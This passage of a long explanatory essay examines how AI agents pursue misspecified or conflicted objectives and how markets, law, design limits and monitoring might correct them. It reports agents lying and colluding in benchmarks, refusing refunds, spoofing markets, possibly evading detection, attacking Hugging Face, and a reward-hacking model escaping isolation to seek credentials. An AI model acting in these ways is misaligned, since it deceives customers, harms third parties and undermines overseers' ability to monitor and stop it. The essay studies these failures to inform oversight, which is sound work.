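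No wording is safe to reuse indefinitely. On the same benchmark, deception disappeared with Opus 4.8 and returned with Fable 5 less than two weeks later, and GPT-6 Sol lied although Astra had not. Changing the model behind an agent changes part of its objective, even if the instruction stays the same, so the operator needs to test the instruction with the new model before release.

### Selling agents that pursue conversion

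A careful instruction from the user doesn't help if the agent also works for someone else. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, warned in a 2026 report that AI agents could steer people towards outcomes that benefit the companies that built them. A shopping agent might, for example, present a sponsored product as a bargain. According to Futurism, the CMA sees a greater risk of manipulation when agents adapt closely to each person and "optimise for engagement, conversion, or other commercial objectives". *Conversion* is the share of visitors who buy, and many online sellers use it to judge their websites.

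Conversion can be a misspecified objective even for the seller. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 visitors buy a coat. An agent that falsely claims only two are left raises this to 60, but 15 of those buyers later return the coat. Conversion rises from 5% to 6%, but completed sales fall from 50 to 45. If only 5 buyers return it, the seller gains and the misled customers lose, which is a conflict of interest. The agent may discover the false claim by trial and error in either case. The CMA has pointed out that algorithms can manipulate consumers without the company explicitly deciding to do so.

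### Who is liable for what the agent does

Lack of intent is unlikely to protect the seller. In civil cases, the test under British consumer law is generally whether a commercial practice misleads the average consumer, and it doesn't require proof that the trader meant to. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself whether a firm has broken this law, and can fine the firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

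Blaming the software has not worked well either. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the case to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but it follows the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers.

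Suppliers mostly fall outside consumer law. A wholesaler that gave a discount because of an invented quote would have to rely on the general law of misrepresentation or fraud, where the agent's state of mind could be a difficult issue. Cartels may be easier to prove, because the vending agents, unlike Dou and colleagues' trading agents, wrote their agreements down. Opus 4.8 wrote that it had confirmed the collusion with both parties. Courts have not settled when an agreement between two programs counts as one between their operators, but an operator that read such messages and did nothing would be in a weak position.

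The user of a shopping agent has less protection. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A wealthy traveller whose agent ignored the word "cheapest" would therefore usually have to pay for the ticket. The airline offered its fares honestly, so any complaint would be against the agent's provider. The complaint would depend on the provider's terms and promises, and the traveller would first have to notice that a cheaper flight had been available.

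## Judging whether competition will correct a bad objective

A traveller who notices that an agent booked the more expensive flight can switch to another agent. If enough customers leave, the provider loses money and has a reason to change the agent's objective. Competition could then correct bad objectives without help from a regulator. Even a provider who doesn't understand the fault can copy a rival who is doing better.

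Trading offers the clearest case. An agent that predicts price moves correctly but loses more on trading costs shrinks its owner's account every day, so the owner either revises the objective or runs out of money. For this kind of correction to work more widely, four things need to hold:

- Customers can see the harm. Users noticed GPT-4o praising absurd business ideas within days, but a traveller who sees only five recommended flights can't tell that the agent left out a cheaper one.
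- They can leave at little cost. Many of the students in the TikTok study wanted everyone to quit, but would have needed payment to quit alone.
- The feedback arrives soon enough. A firm that judges itself by the quarter may not connect this year's departures with a ranking change it made last year.
- The losses fall on the operator. Traders who lose money to a spoofing agent are not its operator's customers, so they have no business to withdraw.

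Competition can correct a bad objective only if customers also have a better alternative. In the Vending-Bench Arena, a customer who disliked the price of water might not find a lower price at the next machine, because the agents running both machines had joined the same cartel.

Competition also works differently on the two kinds of bad objective. A more successful rival may show an operator that its objective is misspecified, which gives the operator good reason to change it. In a conflict of interest, the operator will change the objective only if the customers it loses are worth more than its gains from the harm.

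### Prices that restrain an agent

Prices might restrain an agent even if nobody corrects its objective. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) tests this idea in a model of a whole economy. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives only the author's own views.

Each firm in the model employs workers and owns a fixed amount of AI capacity, such as computing time. An agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. In a software firm, the useful work might be writing a program that customers need, and the proxy score might come from passing tests without solving the problem. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

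*m* × profit + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀),

where *b* is the capacity it diverts to the proxy, *ψ* is the weight on the proxy score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the reward for further diversion shrinks. The remaining term, *m*, is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster that hits all of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe an agent that sacrifices whatever its objective omits, whereas this agent's objective includes profit, so diversion costs it something.

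If all the agents divert more capacity from useful work, firms have less useful AI work for their engineers to build on and want fewer engineers, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so diverting more of it costs more. With the values in Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity raises the profit from the next unit by about 59% at a fixed wage, because useful capacity is scarcer, and by about 74% once the wage has fallen. The fall in wages therefore adds a modest restraint to the one that scarcity already provides, but neither restrains an agent whose objective contains only the test score.

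Shared risk makes competition less effective at correcting a bad objective. In the model, more diversion makes a common disaster more likely. Pinter's real-world example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. A disaster destroys part of every firm's income but does not change the proxy score, since a coding agent has already passed its test. When agents expect a disaster, their objective gives less weight to profit and more to the proxy, so they divert more and make the disaster more likely.

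The same agents with the same objective can therefore end up in very different places. In Pinter's example, a disaster destroys 99% of output, and three levels of diversion are consistent with the risk they create:

| Share of capacity diverted | Chance of a disaster | Output before any disaster (no diversion = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 |

The middle outcome, 35%, is unstable. If agents keep adjusting to the diversion they last expected, a small departure from 35% grows until diversion reaches 3% or 87%. People are much worse off at 87% than at 3%, but no single firm can move the economy back to 3%, because its own agent hardly affects the shared risk.

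In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that reduces the weight on the proxy. This reduces diversion, but when every firm does it, demand for workers rises and pushes up wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable and undo part of the improvement. Each owner ignores this effect and can end up buying too much verification. A small coordinated cut in verification would therefore make people better off, unless there is shared risk, in which case verification also makes disasters less likely and the overall effect could go either way. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare in the model because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output.

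Nobody has measured the quantities this model needs, so Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, three times each, for an imagined population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers implied a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1% and 7% of capacity and an annual chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. This is only weakly reassuring because the low diversion came mostly from the language models' guesses about how agents behave without shared risk. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied implied disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter's model also leaves out firms that switch between AI providers, so it can't show whether losing customers would discipline those providers.

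### Purchases that don't match what people want

Prices can restrain or inform people only if they reflect what people want, and shopping agents may weaken that link. Hadfield and Koh describe two distortions that arise when an agent's choices differ from its user's preferences. The user may get the wrong mix of goods at current prices, as if they had made a mistake themselves. When many people use such agents, prices may also stop reflecting what people want, which misleads producers.

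Suppose 10,000 people send agents to buy a hot drink. Half want tea and half want coffee, and each agent has a 10% chance of buying the wrong one. About 500 tea drinkers get coffee and 500 coffee drinkers get tea. Total demand for each drink stays the same, so prices are still right, but about 1,000 people have a drink they didn't want. According to Hadfield and Koh, such errors don't distort prices if each buyer has little effect on prices and the errors are independent and average zero. Even under these conditions, individual buyers can still get the wrong product.

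Suppose 5,000 people want coffee and 5,000 want tea, but all their agents run on one model that is biased towards coffee. If 1,000 tea drinkers get coffee, demand becomes 6,000 to 4,000, the price of coffee rises, and growers plant more coffee than people want. Independent errors can also fail to cancel. If 8,000 people want coffee and 2,000 want tea, a 10% error rate in each group moves 800 purchases away from coffee and only 200 towards it.

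Real shopping agents seem unlikely to meet the second condition, because many run on the same few models and share habits such as treating customer ratings as nearly decisive. But the errors don't always hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh in which the gap between choices and preferences lowers market prices, sometimes enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

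Even an assistant that knows exactly what each person wants can leave some people worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a shop that sells two of three products. An AI assistant can search all three and shows each shopper the best two for them. The shoppers then choose for themselves, but give too much weight to whichever of price and quality differs proportionally more between the two.

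In an invented example, a shopper would get $100 of value from a premium vacuum cleaner, $70 from a middling one and $40 from a basic one. The shop stocks only the premium and basic models. In both comparisons below, prices differ proportionally more than quality does, so the shopper gives quality only half its proper weight.

| | Price | Value minus price | As the shopper perceives it |
|---|---|---|---|
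| Without the assistant: premium | $40 | $60 | $10 |
| Without the assistant: basic | $12 | $28 | $8 |
| With the assistant: premium | $38 | $62 | $12 |
| With the assistant: middling | $20 | $50 | $15 |

Without the assistant, the shopper buys the premium model and is $60 better off. When the shopper uses the assistant, it correctly ranks the premium model first, and competition has made that model $2 cheaper. But the premium model looks expensive next to the middling one, so the shopper buys the middling one and is only $50 better off.

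Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. In their model it affects only some shoppers, and consumers as a group gain from the assistant when the shop stocks the premium and basic products. An agent that chose for the shopper would avoid the faulty comparison, although sellers would then set different prices. More choice can also raise prices. If the shop stocks the premium and middling products, adding the basic one through the assistant can make both more expensive, because the seller of the middling product may give up its poorest customers rather than cut its price for everyone.

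These results are theoretical and depend on a particular kind of attention error, but they show a harm that competition between assistants would not easily correct. The shopper saw the best product, chose freely and paid $20 less than before, so they have no obvious reason to look for another assistant.

### Creators who compete for clicks

Competition can also make a flawed objective more harmful, because the people an agent ranks adapt to that objective. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a place in a feed. Each decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as misleading headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users ignore any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else.

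Suppose an article made with no effort and no tricks is worth 1 to the user, quality raises that value, and tricks lower it. Engagement is quality plus tricks, and tricks take no effort.

| Article | Quality | Tricks | Value to the user | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good and honest | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pure clickbait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good, with clickbait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

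An honest article loses even to pure clickbait. Users tolerate more tricks in a higher-quality article, so the best-made articles also carry the most clickbait. Creators add tricks until users gain nothing from reading. If the feed showed articles at random, creators would have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and users would get plain articles worth 1 to them.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking serves users worse than random display when all users have the same tolerance for tricks and get some value from a plain article. If they get none from a plain article, both methods give them zero value. When users differ in their tolerance, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random display. The result therefore doesn't justify random feeds in general, which would also lose the benefit of matching items to people's interests.

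Users in this model can leave, but this only guarantees that they do at least as well as they would elsewhere. If a rival feed offered a value of 0.5, creators on the first feed would have to give users at least that much. If the rival also ranked by engagement, it would offer users no value, so they would gain nothing from having a choice. The model also assumes that users know what an item is worth before they open it. Real clickbait works by hiding this, so people could end up worse off than the model allows.

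The platform may have its own reason to rank by quality, since doing so can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when users differ enough in their tolerance for clickbait. Creators competing for clicks each target one group of users and invest little, whereas under quality ranking one good article can attract every group. But the platform would have to measure quality, and an ordinary A/B test wouldn't reveal the benefit because creators wouldn't rewrite their articles for a small test group.

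When users are alike, making tricks harder also lowers the average quality of what they read, because creators still use the tricks and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, so that creators don't have to work out how to game them.

The evidence from real feeds is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used the ratings from Milli and colleagues' Twitter research and found that angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement feed. If likes measure quality, this fits their prediction that tricks and quality go together, but people may simply like angry tweets.

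### Agents trained to win an audience

Rivalry can lead operators to deliberately write harsher objectives. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that bargain for their owners. Suppose a machine is worth $100 to a buyer and costs a seller $60, so a sale creates $40 to share. Either side can gain by telling its agent to accept no less than $25 of that $40, if the other side's agent is flexible. If both sides do this, no price satisfies both agents and the sale falls through.

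Operators can also train agents directly on what wins customers. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulations of sales, elections and social media. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the sales task, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote two pitches. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on the pitches and chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitches that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The social media task worked the same way, with posts about news articles. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024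 new products or articles for false claims.

| Task, model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
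| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The headline 6.3% means that Llama's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above an even 50%, not that it sold 6.3% more products. That figure comes from imitation, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. A difference that small could easily be chance in a test of 1,024 products. Qwen's disinformation rose by about 31 posts per thousand, which is far too much to attribute to chance. But Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter after the same training, even though Llama also won more often.

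The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. When people compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, so the effect of training wasn't limited to simulated shoppers.

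The experiment is weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests. Both pitches in each training comparison came from the same model, and a monopolist that trained the model on customer approval would teach it the same habits. The audience also never received the products, so nobody could return a watch case, warn a friend or sue the seller. Those responses might correct a deceptive seller in a real market. The results are better evidence of the effects of training a model on which pitch customers choose while ignoring what happens afterward.

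### A test for a given market

Take one harm at a time, since competition may correct one fault of an agent and leave another. For the customers who suffer it, estimate:

- *n*, the share who would notice it
- *s*, the share of those who would then leave for something better
- *V*, the future profit the operator loses with each customer who leaves
- *g*, the profit per affected customer that the operator would give up by fixing the objective.

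Competition gives the operator a reason to fix the objective if

*n* × *s* × *V* > *g*.

Suppose a shopping agent earns an extra $4 per user by favouring sponsored products, and each user is worth $50 in future profit. If 30% of users notice and 40% of those leave, the operator loses $6 of future profit per user, which is more than it gains, so it should stop. If only 5% notice, it loses $1 and has a reason to continue. When the objective is simply misspecified, the gain *g* may be zero or negative, so even a small loss of customers gives the operator reason to change the objective, provided it can trace the loss to it.

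*V* should exclude losses that arrive after the operator has stopped counting. Harm to people who aren't customers adds nothing to the left-hand side unless a court or regulator makes the operator pay for it. The effect of customers leaving also depends on how they choose a replacement. If they choose their next chatbot by how pleasant its answers are, the most flattering one will gain their business.

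Here is a rough application to cases from earlier sections:

| Harm | Where the test points | Is competition likely to correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| A trading agent loses its owner's money on costs | The owner sees the loss and bears all of it | Yes |
| A chatbot praises absurd ideas | Many users notice and can leave easily | Often, if the flattery is obvious |
| A chatbot flatters people about their quarrels | Users prefer the harmful answers | No, it may make this worse |
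| A shopping agent picks a dearer flight | Leaving is easy, but few users notice | Only if someone publishes comparisons |
| A feed keeps people longer than they wanted | Some users regret it, but their friends are there | Weakly and slowly |
| A trading agent spoofs | The victims are not customers | No |

An operator, or a researcher with access to its users, can measure part of this by telling a random group of shoppers how much more they paid than the price of the cheapest suitable option, telling another group nothing, and counting how many in each group leave. If 12% of the informed shoppers leave and 1% of the others do, customers are willing to switch but can't see the harm, so published price comparisons could help. If hardly anyone in either group leaves, customers may not mind the extra cost or may have nowhere better to go, and a short survey could show which.

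## Limiting the pursuit and monitoring the agent in use

An operator who knows that an objective is imperfect can act before customers leave, either by limiting how hard or how far the agent pursues the objective or by giving it better information about what people want. The table applies some of these remedies to the five-item feed, in which item E attracts the most clicks but is worth nothing to users, and item D is the best.

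| Remedy | Average click rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| None: always show the most-clicked item | 10.0% | 0 |
| Stop raising the pressure at the best point (*b* = 0.28) | 8.0% | 1.2 |
| Choose at random between the two most-clicked items | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| Stay close to an editor's selection that seldom includes E | 7.5% | 3.2 |
| Ban misleading headlines, then show the most-clicked item | 8.0% | 4.0 |
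| Add an accurate survey of value to the click rate | 8.0% | 4.0 |

The last three do best because an editor, a rule or a survey supplies knowledge that click rates lack.

### Limits the agent may not cross

A hard constraint rules out an option no matter how well it scores on the objective. A ban on misleading headlines excludes E however many clicks it would attract. Constraints also rule out some good options, as when a $500 limit blocks a sensible order for $510. They don't cover harms that nobody foresaw, and an agent often has a reason to go right up to the limit.

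Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a much broader constraint, which keeps everything the objective omits at its present level. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided that the objective correctly values what it includes. But the constraint can also block useful trade-offs. In their recommender example, suppose advertising revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The four values total 16, and their squares add up to 100, which is the limit. If diversity and well-being may not fall, the agent can't improve anything, although an even split would raise the total to 20. The operator also needs a list of everything worth protecting, which is long and partly unknown.

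### Stopping early and staying close to known behaviour

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer first sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the next step would raise the proxy, per unit of change in behaviour, by less than

sin θ × the gain from an unobstructed step straight towards the proxy.

The threshold is 17% of that gain for an angle of 10 degrees and 50% for 30 degrees, so optimization stops sooner when the proxy is less trusted. The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as the reward under any goal within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the reward under most of the possible goals would have kept rising.

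If the real angle is larger than θ, the fall can be as bad as it would be without the rule. An operator can estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of outcomes, but measuring the change in behaviour takes a lot of resources for a large system.

A penalty for moving away from known behaviour works similarly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse an agent that maximises λ times its expected proxy score, minus its distance from a base behaviour. For a feed, the solution is to show each item in proportion to

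its share in the base behaviour × exp(λ × click rate).

The five-item feed already follows this rule, with λ as the pressure *b* and a base that shows every item equally. A better base makes a large difference. If an editor gives items A to E shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 39% and 1%, the average value at *b* = 0.5 is 3.2, compared with 1.1 when the base is equal shares. But at *b* = 2, E gets 58% of showings and the average value drops to 1.7, below the 2.0 of the editor's selection alone. An item that the editor never shows can't appear at any pressure, so the penalty also keeps out good items that the editor missed.

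Developers use this kind of penalty to keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. The penalty also preserves any undesirable behavior the original had.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent can choose at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of its options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2016 proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, who called such agents quantilizers. An option in the top tenth is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from the whole list, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of such a draw.

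Suppose one supplier in 1,000 is a fraud that would cost the buyer $10,000. Choosing at random from the full list gives an expected loss of $10. Choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth gives an expected loss of at most $100, even if every fraud scores high enough to be in that group. An agent that always picks the top-scoring supplier would lose the full $10,000 if that supplier is a fraud.

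The agent gives up some quality in return, because it often passes over the best honest supplier. Random choice also suits some tasks badly, since a user who asks for the cheapest flight doesn't want a random one from the cheapest tenth. The protection also depends on the list of suppliers, because even a random draw is dangerous if fraudsters can register 500 fake ones.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

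Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent treat its written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the settings they have in mind. The probability that a designer writes a particular objective is then proportional to

exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces in those settings),

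where β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written objective to the possible intentions.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot rewarded for reaching a target quickly and staying off grass. The training maps contain no lava, so "avoid lava" and "ignore lava" would have produced the same behaviour, and the written objective doesn't indicate which the designer wanted. When the robot meets lava, it treats the designer's intent as uncertain and goes round. In the simulations, agents that reasoned this way did substantially better than agents that took the objective literally.

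A purchasing agent could reason in the same way. Suppose its operator wrote "lowest price" when every supplier sold genuine handbags, and a new supplier now offers counterfeits. A genuine bag costs $100 and is worth $120 to the operator, and a counterfeit costs $60. If the operator cares only about the label, the counterfeit saves $40. If counterfeits are worthless, buying one is $80 worse than buying a genuine bag. If the two cases are equally likely, the counterfeit is on average $20 worse, and a risk-averse agent has even more reason to avoid it.

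The agent may also avoid a good new supplier, although asking the user can reduce this problem. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that ask about the cases where they are most uncertain. An exact answer is also hard to calculate, because the agent must work out how it would have behaved under every objective the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations, which they tested in small grid worlds.

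The method also assumes that the written objective served its writer well in the original setting. If misleading headlines were already common when an operator chose clicks as the objective, the agent has no reason to think that the operator objects to them. If the operator's interests conflict with those of users, the agent would correctly infer that the operator wants advertising revenue, but that inference doesn't help users.

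A designer can supply better evidence of the intended goal by writing several objectives. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method in which the designer writes a separate objective for each training environment, and the method then estimates the single goal behind them all. A shop owner might write one objective for fresh food and another for electronics, which is easier than writing one that suits both.

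### Changing the objective as the agent works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model an operator who reviews the results at regular intervals and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the agent off. At each review, the operator should use an objective that includes the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources.

The recommender starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. Suppose its objective names revenue and quality, and it raises each by 0.5 a month at the expense of diversity and well-being, which stay equal to each other as they fall. The total rises from 16 to 20 after eight months, when all four stand at 5. After a year it is back at 16, with diversity and well-being down to 1. An operator who looked only at the annual total would think nothing had changed. A review after nine months would show revenue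 and quality at 5.5 and the other two at 4.4, so the next objective should name diversity and well-being.

Combining reviews with the constraint on unnamed attributes works even better. The operator first lets the agent trade well-being against revenue while diversity and quality stay fixed, which brings well-being and revenue to 5 each and the total to 18. The operator then lets the agent trade diversity against quality in the same way, and the total reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method leads to the best possible outcome in their model.

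The operator knows the value of every attribute, including hard-to-measure ones. The agent must also change things slowly enough for the operator to react, and must not obstruct changes to its objective. Without the constraint on unnamed attributes, the agent must also avoid wasting resources. If it may destroy diversity for almost no gain in revenue, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

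### Adding a survey to the five-item feed

Suppose the operator of the five-item feed now scores each item by

click rate + *w* × average survey answer,

where the survey asks how valuable the item was. If the answers are accurate, D scores 8 + 4*w* and E scores 10. D reaches the top once *w* exceeds 0.5, that is, once one point of value counts for more than 0.5 percentage points of clicks.

A weight just above 0.5 is fragile because real survey averages contain random error. The table assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 for each item.

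| Weight *w* | Chance that E outranks D | Chance that C outranks D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4% |

Giving the survey more weight protects better against clickbait, but the choice between good items then depends on luck more often. Collecting four times as many answers would halve the errors and reduce the 32% to 17%.

Chance errors in the survey matter more in a large feed. Among 1,000 items like C, the largest positive error would be about +3.2. At *w* = 2, the item with that error would score about 16.5, while D scores 16. The operator therefore needs to discount high averages based on few answers.

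Gaming is harder to correct. Suppose the publisher of E recruits fans who all report a value of 10. At *w* = 1, E regains the top position once its average exceeds 2, so 20% of its answers need to be fake. At *w* = 2, 30% need to be fake. Fans can easily reach those shares if anyone can press a rating button, but not if the feed asks randomly chosen users.

### What to watch after launch

After launch, the most useful warning is a proxy that improves while a measure closer to the outcome gets worse. Some examples:

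| Agent | Measure that looks good | Warning sign | How often to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Clicks or watch time rise | Survey answers worsen, or holdout users on the old version stay longer | Weekly, and monthly for the holdout |
| Shopkeeper | Profit rises | More refund requests, payment disputes or unanswered complaints | Daily |
| Shopping assistant | More completed purchases | More returns, or a wider gap between the price paid and the cheapest suitable offer | Weekly |
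| Trading agent | Value of holdings rises | Sales bring in less than the recorded value, or cancelled orders increase | Continuously |

The operator should choose warning measures that the agent can influence as little as possible. In the vending-machine test, Claude Opus 5 refused almost all refund requests, so its record would have looked excellent if the operator had counted only the refunds paid. The operator needs to count the requests. The operator should also keep some warning measures out of training, because an agent trained to keep them low may learn to avoid detection, as Byrd's trading agents may have done.

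How often to check depends on how fast harm can build up. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so an hourly check would have been useless without an automatic stop. A slower agent may produce too little data for frequent checks. If refund requests normally follow 1% of orders, detecting a rise to 1.5% takes about 3,500 orders (at 5% significance and 80% power), which is a week of orders for a shop with 500 a day and almost six months for a shop with 20. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Thirty independent checks at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one, so an operator who checks daily needs a stricter threshold for each check.

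A small shop can learn more by reading a sample of what the agent wrote. If 2% of its emails to suppliers contain a lie, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Monitoring costs money, and in Pinter's model firms can buy too much verification when they share no risk of disaster.

Somebody must be able to stop the agent without asking permission, and that person's pay should not depend on the proxy. The operator also has to decide in advance what stopping involves, because a trading agent that stops running may leave orders open in the market, and a shop that closes still owes refunds.

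An outside auditor needs a record that includes:

- the exact objective, whose outcome it stands for and over what period
- the model version, hidden instructions, tools and spending powers, with the date of every change
- the agent's actions and its messages to customers, suppliers and rivals
- the warning measures, the holdout results and a list of what nobody measured
- every alarm, who dealt with it, what they decided and why.

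The decisions show most clearly whether an operator who saw complaints rise had a misspecified objective or a conflict of interest.

### Testing preferences in economic games

An operator or regulator can also study an agent before launch. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose having AI agents play the games economists use to measure people's preferences. In a trust game, for example, one player hands over money, the amount grows, and the other player decides how much to return. The evaluator varies the payoffs, roles and wording, then fits a formula that predicts the agent's choices.

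In one reported trial, GPT-4o played three kinds of game in 50 sessions of 18 scenarios each. Its guilt parameter, which measures how much a player dislikes having more than the other, was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. In the standard formula, a player who gets $10 while the other gets $4 values that outcome at $10 minus guilt times the $6 difference. That comes to about $6.00 for GPT-4o and $8.60 for a typical person. GPT-4o would therefore prefer an equal split of $7 each, while the person would keep the $10.

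GPT-4o's choices also changed very little when the payoffs changed. Chen and colleagues call such assistants "nice but naïve", which fits the Claude model that gave away discounts and tungsten cubes in Anthropic's office shop.

An agent that cooperates with the other player in a game can still harm people outside it. Chen and colleagues had two GPT-4o agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, without communicating, under an instruction not to undermine profits. The agents' prices gradually rose to the monopoly level and sometimes above it. The researchers also fine-tuned a version on a few hundred examples of choices that give weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. That version resisted stable collusion, and its prices moved towards the competitive level when the instructions encouraged it to explore. A test for a pricing agent therefore has to measure what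 customers pay as well as how the agents treat each other.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent's certificate cover only one combination of model version, instructions, tools, market and decision rights, and expire when any of these changes. Auditors would test the agent through controlled access, so the firm would not have to publish its code or training data. A firm whose agent passed would get some legal protection if the agent later caused harm.

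That protection would give a firm a reason to train its agent to recognise the games and play fairly only in them, which it could do. Chen and colleagues propose varying the payoffs and wording, treating deliberate evasion as a violation, and checking for fair play that ignores the payoffs. But GPT-4o ignored the payoffs without any attempt to cheat, so this pattern alone can't identify a dishonest firm. GPT-4o is also an old model, and there is still little evidence of how well behaviour in games predicts behaviour in real markets.

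### Narrower tasks, limited capability or richer objectives

Researchers disagree about which of these approaches should come first. The economist Daron Acemoglu favours narrower tasks. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that developers repeatedly retrain one general model to score well on many imperfect measures, and that each round of retraining may distort its behaviour elsewhere. He points to the attack on Hugging Face, in which an agent's reasoning included "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the version published in The Korea Times as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and applications that each do one kind of work, such as legal work.

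Acemoglu suspects the distortion but says nobody can be sure because the models are so opaque. One experiment supports his suspicion. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated security tests it escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. Anthropic designed the experiment to provoke such behaviour, so it shows that learning to exploit loopholes can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training.

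Training a model on one task can also improve its behavior on others. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on games, its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety training rose from 0.22 to 0.84. Restricting every model to one task would give up such benefits.

There is also a stronger case for narrow tasks than for simple measures. Narrowing the task, as with the 40 vetted suppliers, leaves an agent fewer extreme options. Simplifying the measure usually means omitting more from it, and Vending-Bench's only measure, the bank balance, did not account for honesty.

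Marklund and colleagues argue for limiting agents' capability. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes and stay fixed while the agent works. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and passed safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator that runs the tests. These changes, which an incompetent agent could not make, raise the risk of a large blackout.

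Their main theorem gives the least information an objective must contain to keep a highly capable agent safe:

bits of information ≥ *D* / *p*.

Here *p* is the chance that such an agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, and *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that no practical objective is safe at very high capability. They also prove that, for some objective with limited information, an agent under some intermediate level of optimisation pressure does better than one that knows nothing about its environment. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but an operator can't use it to find that level.

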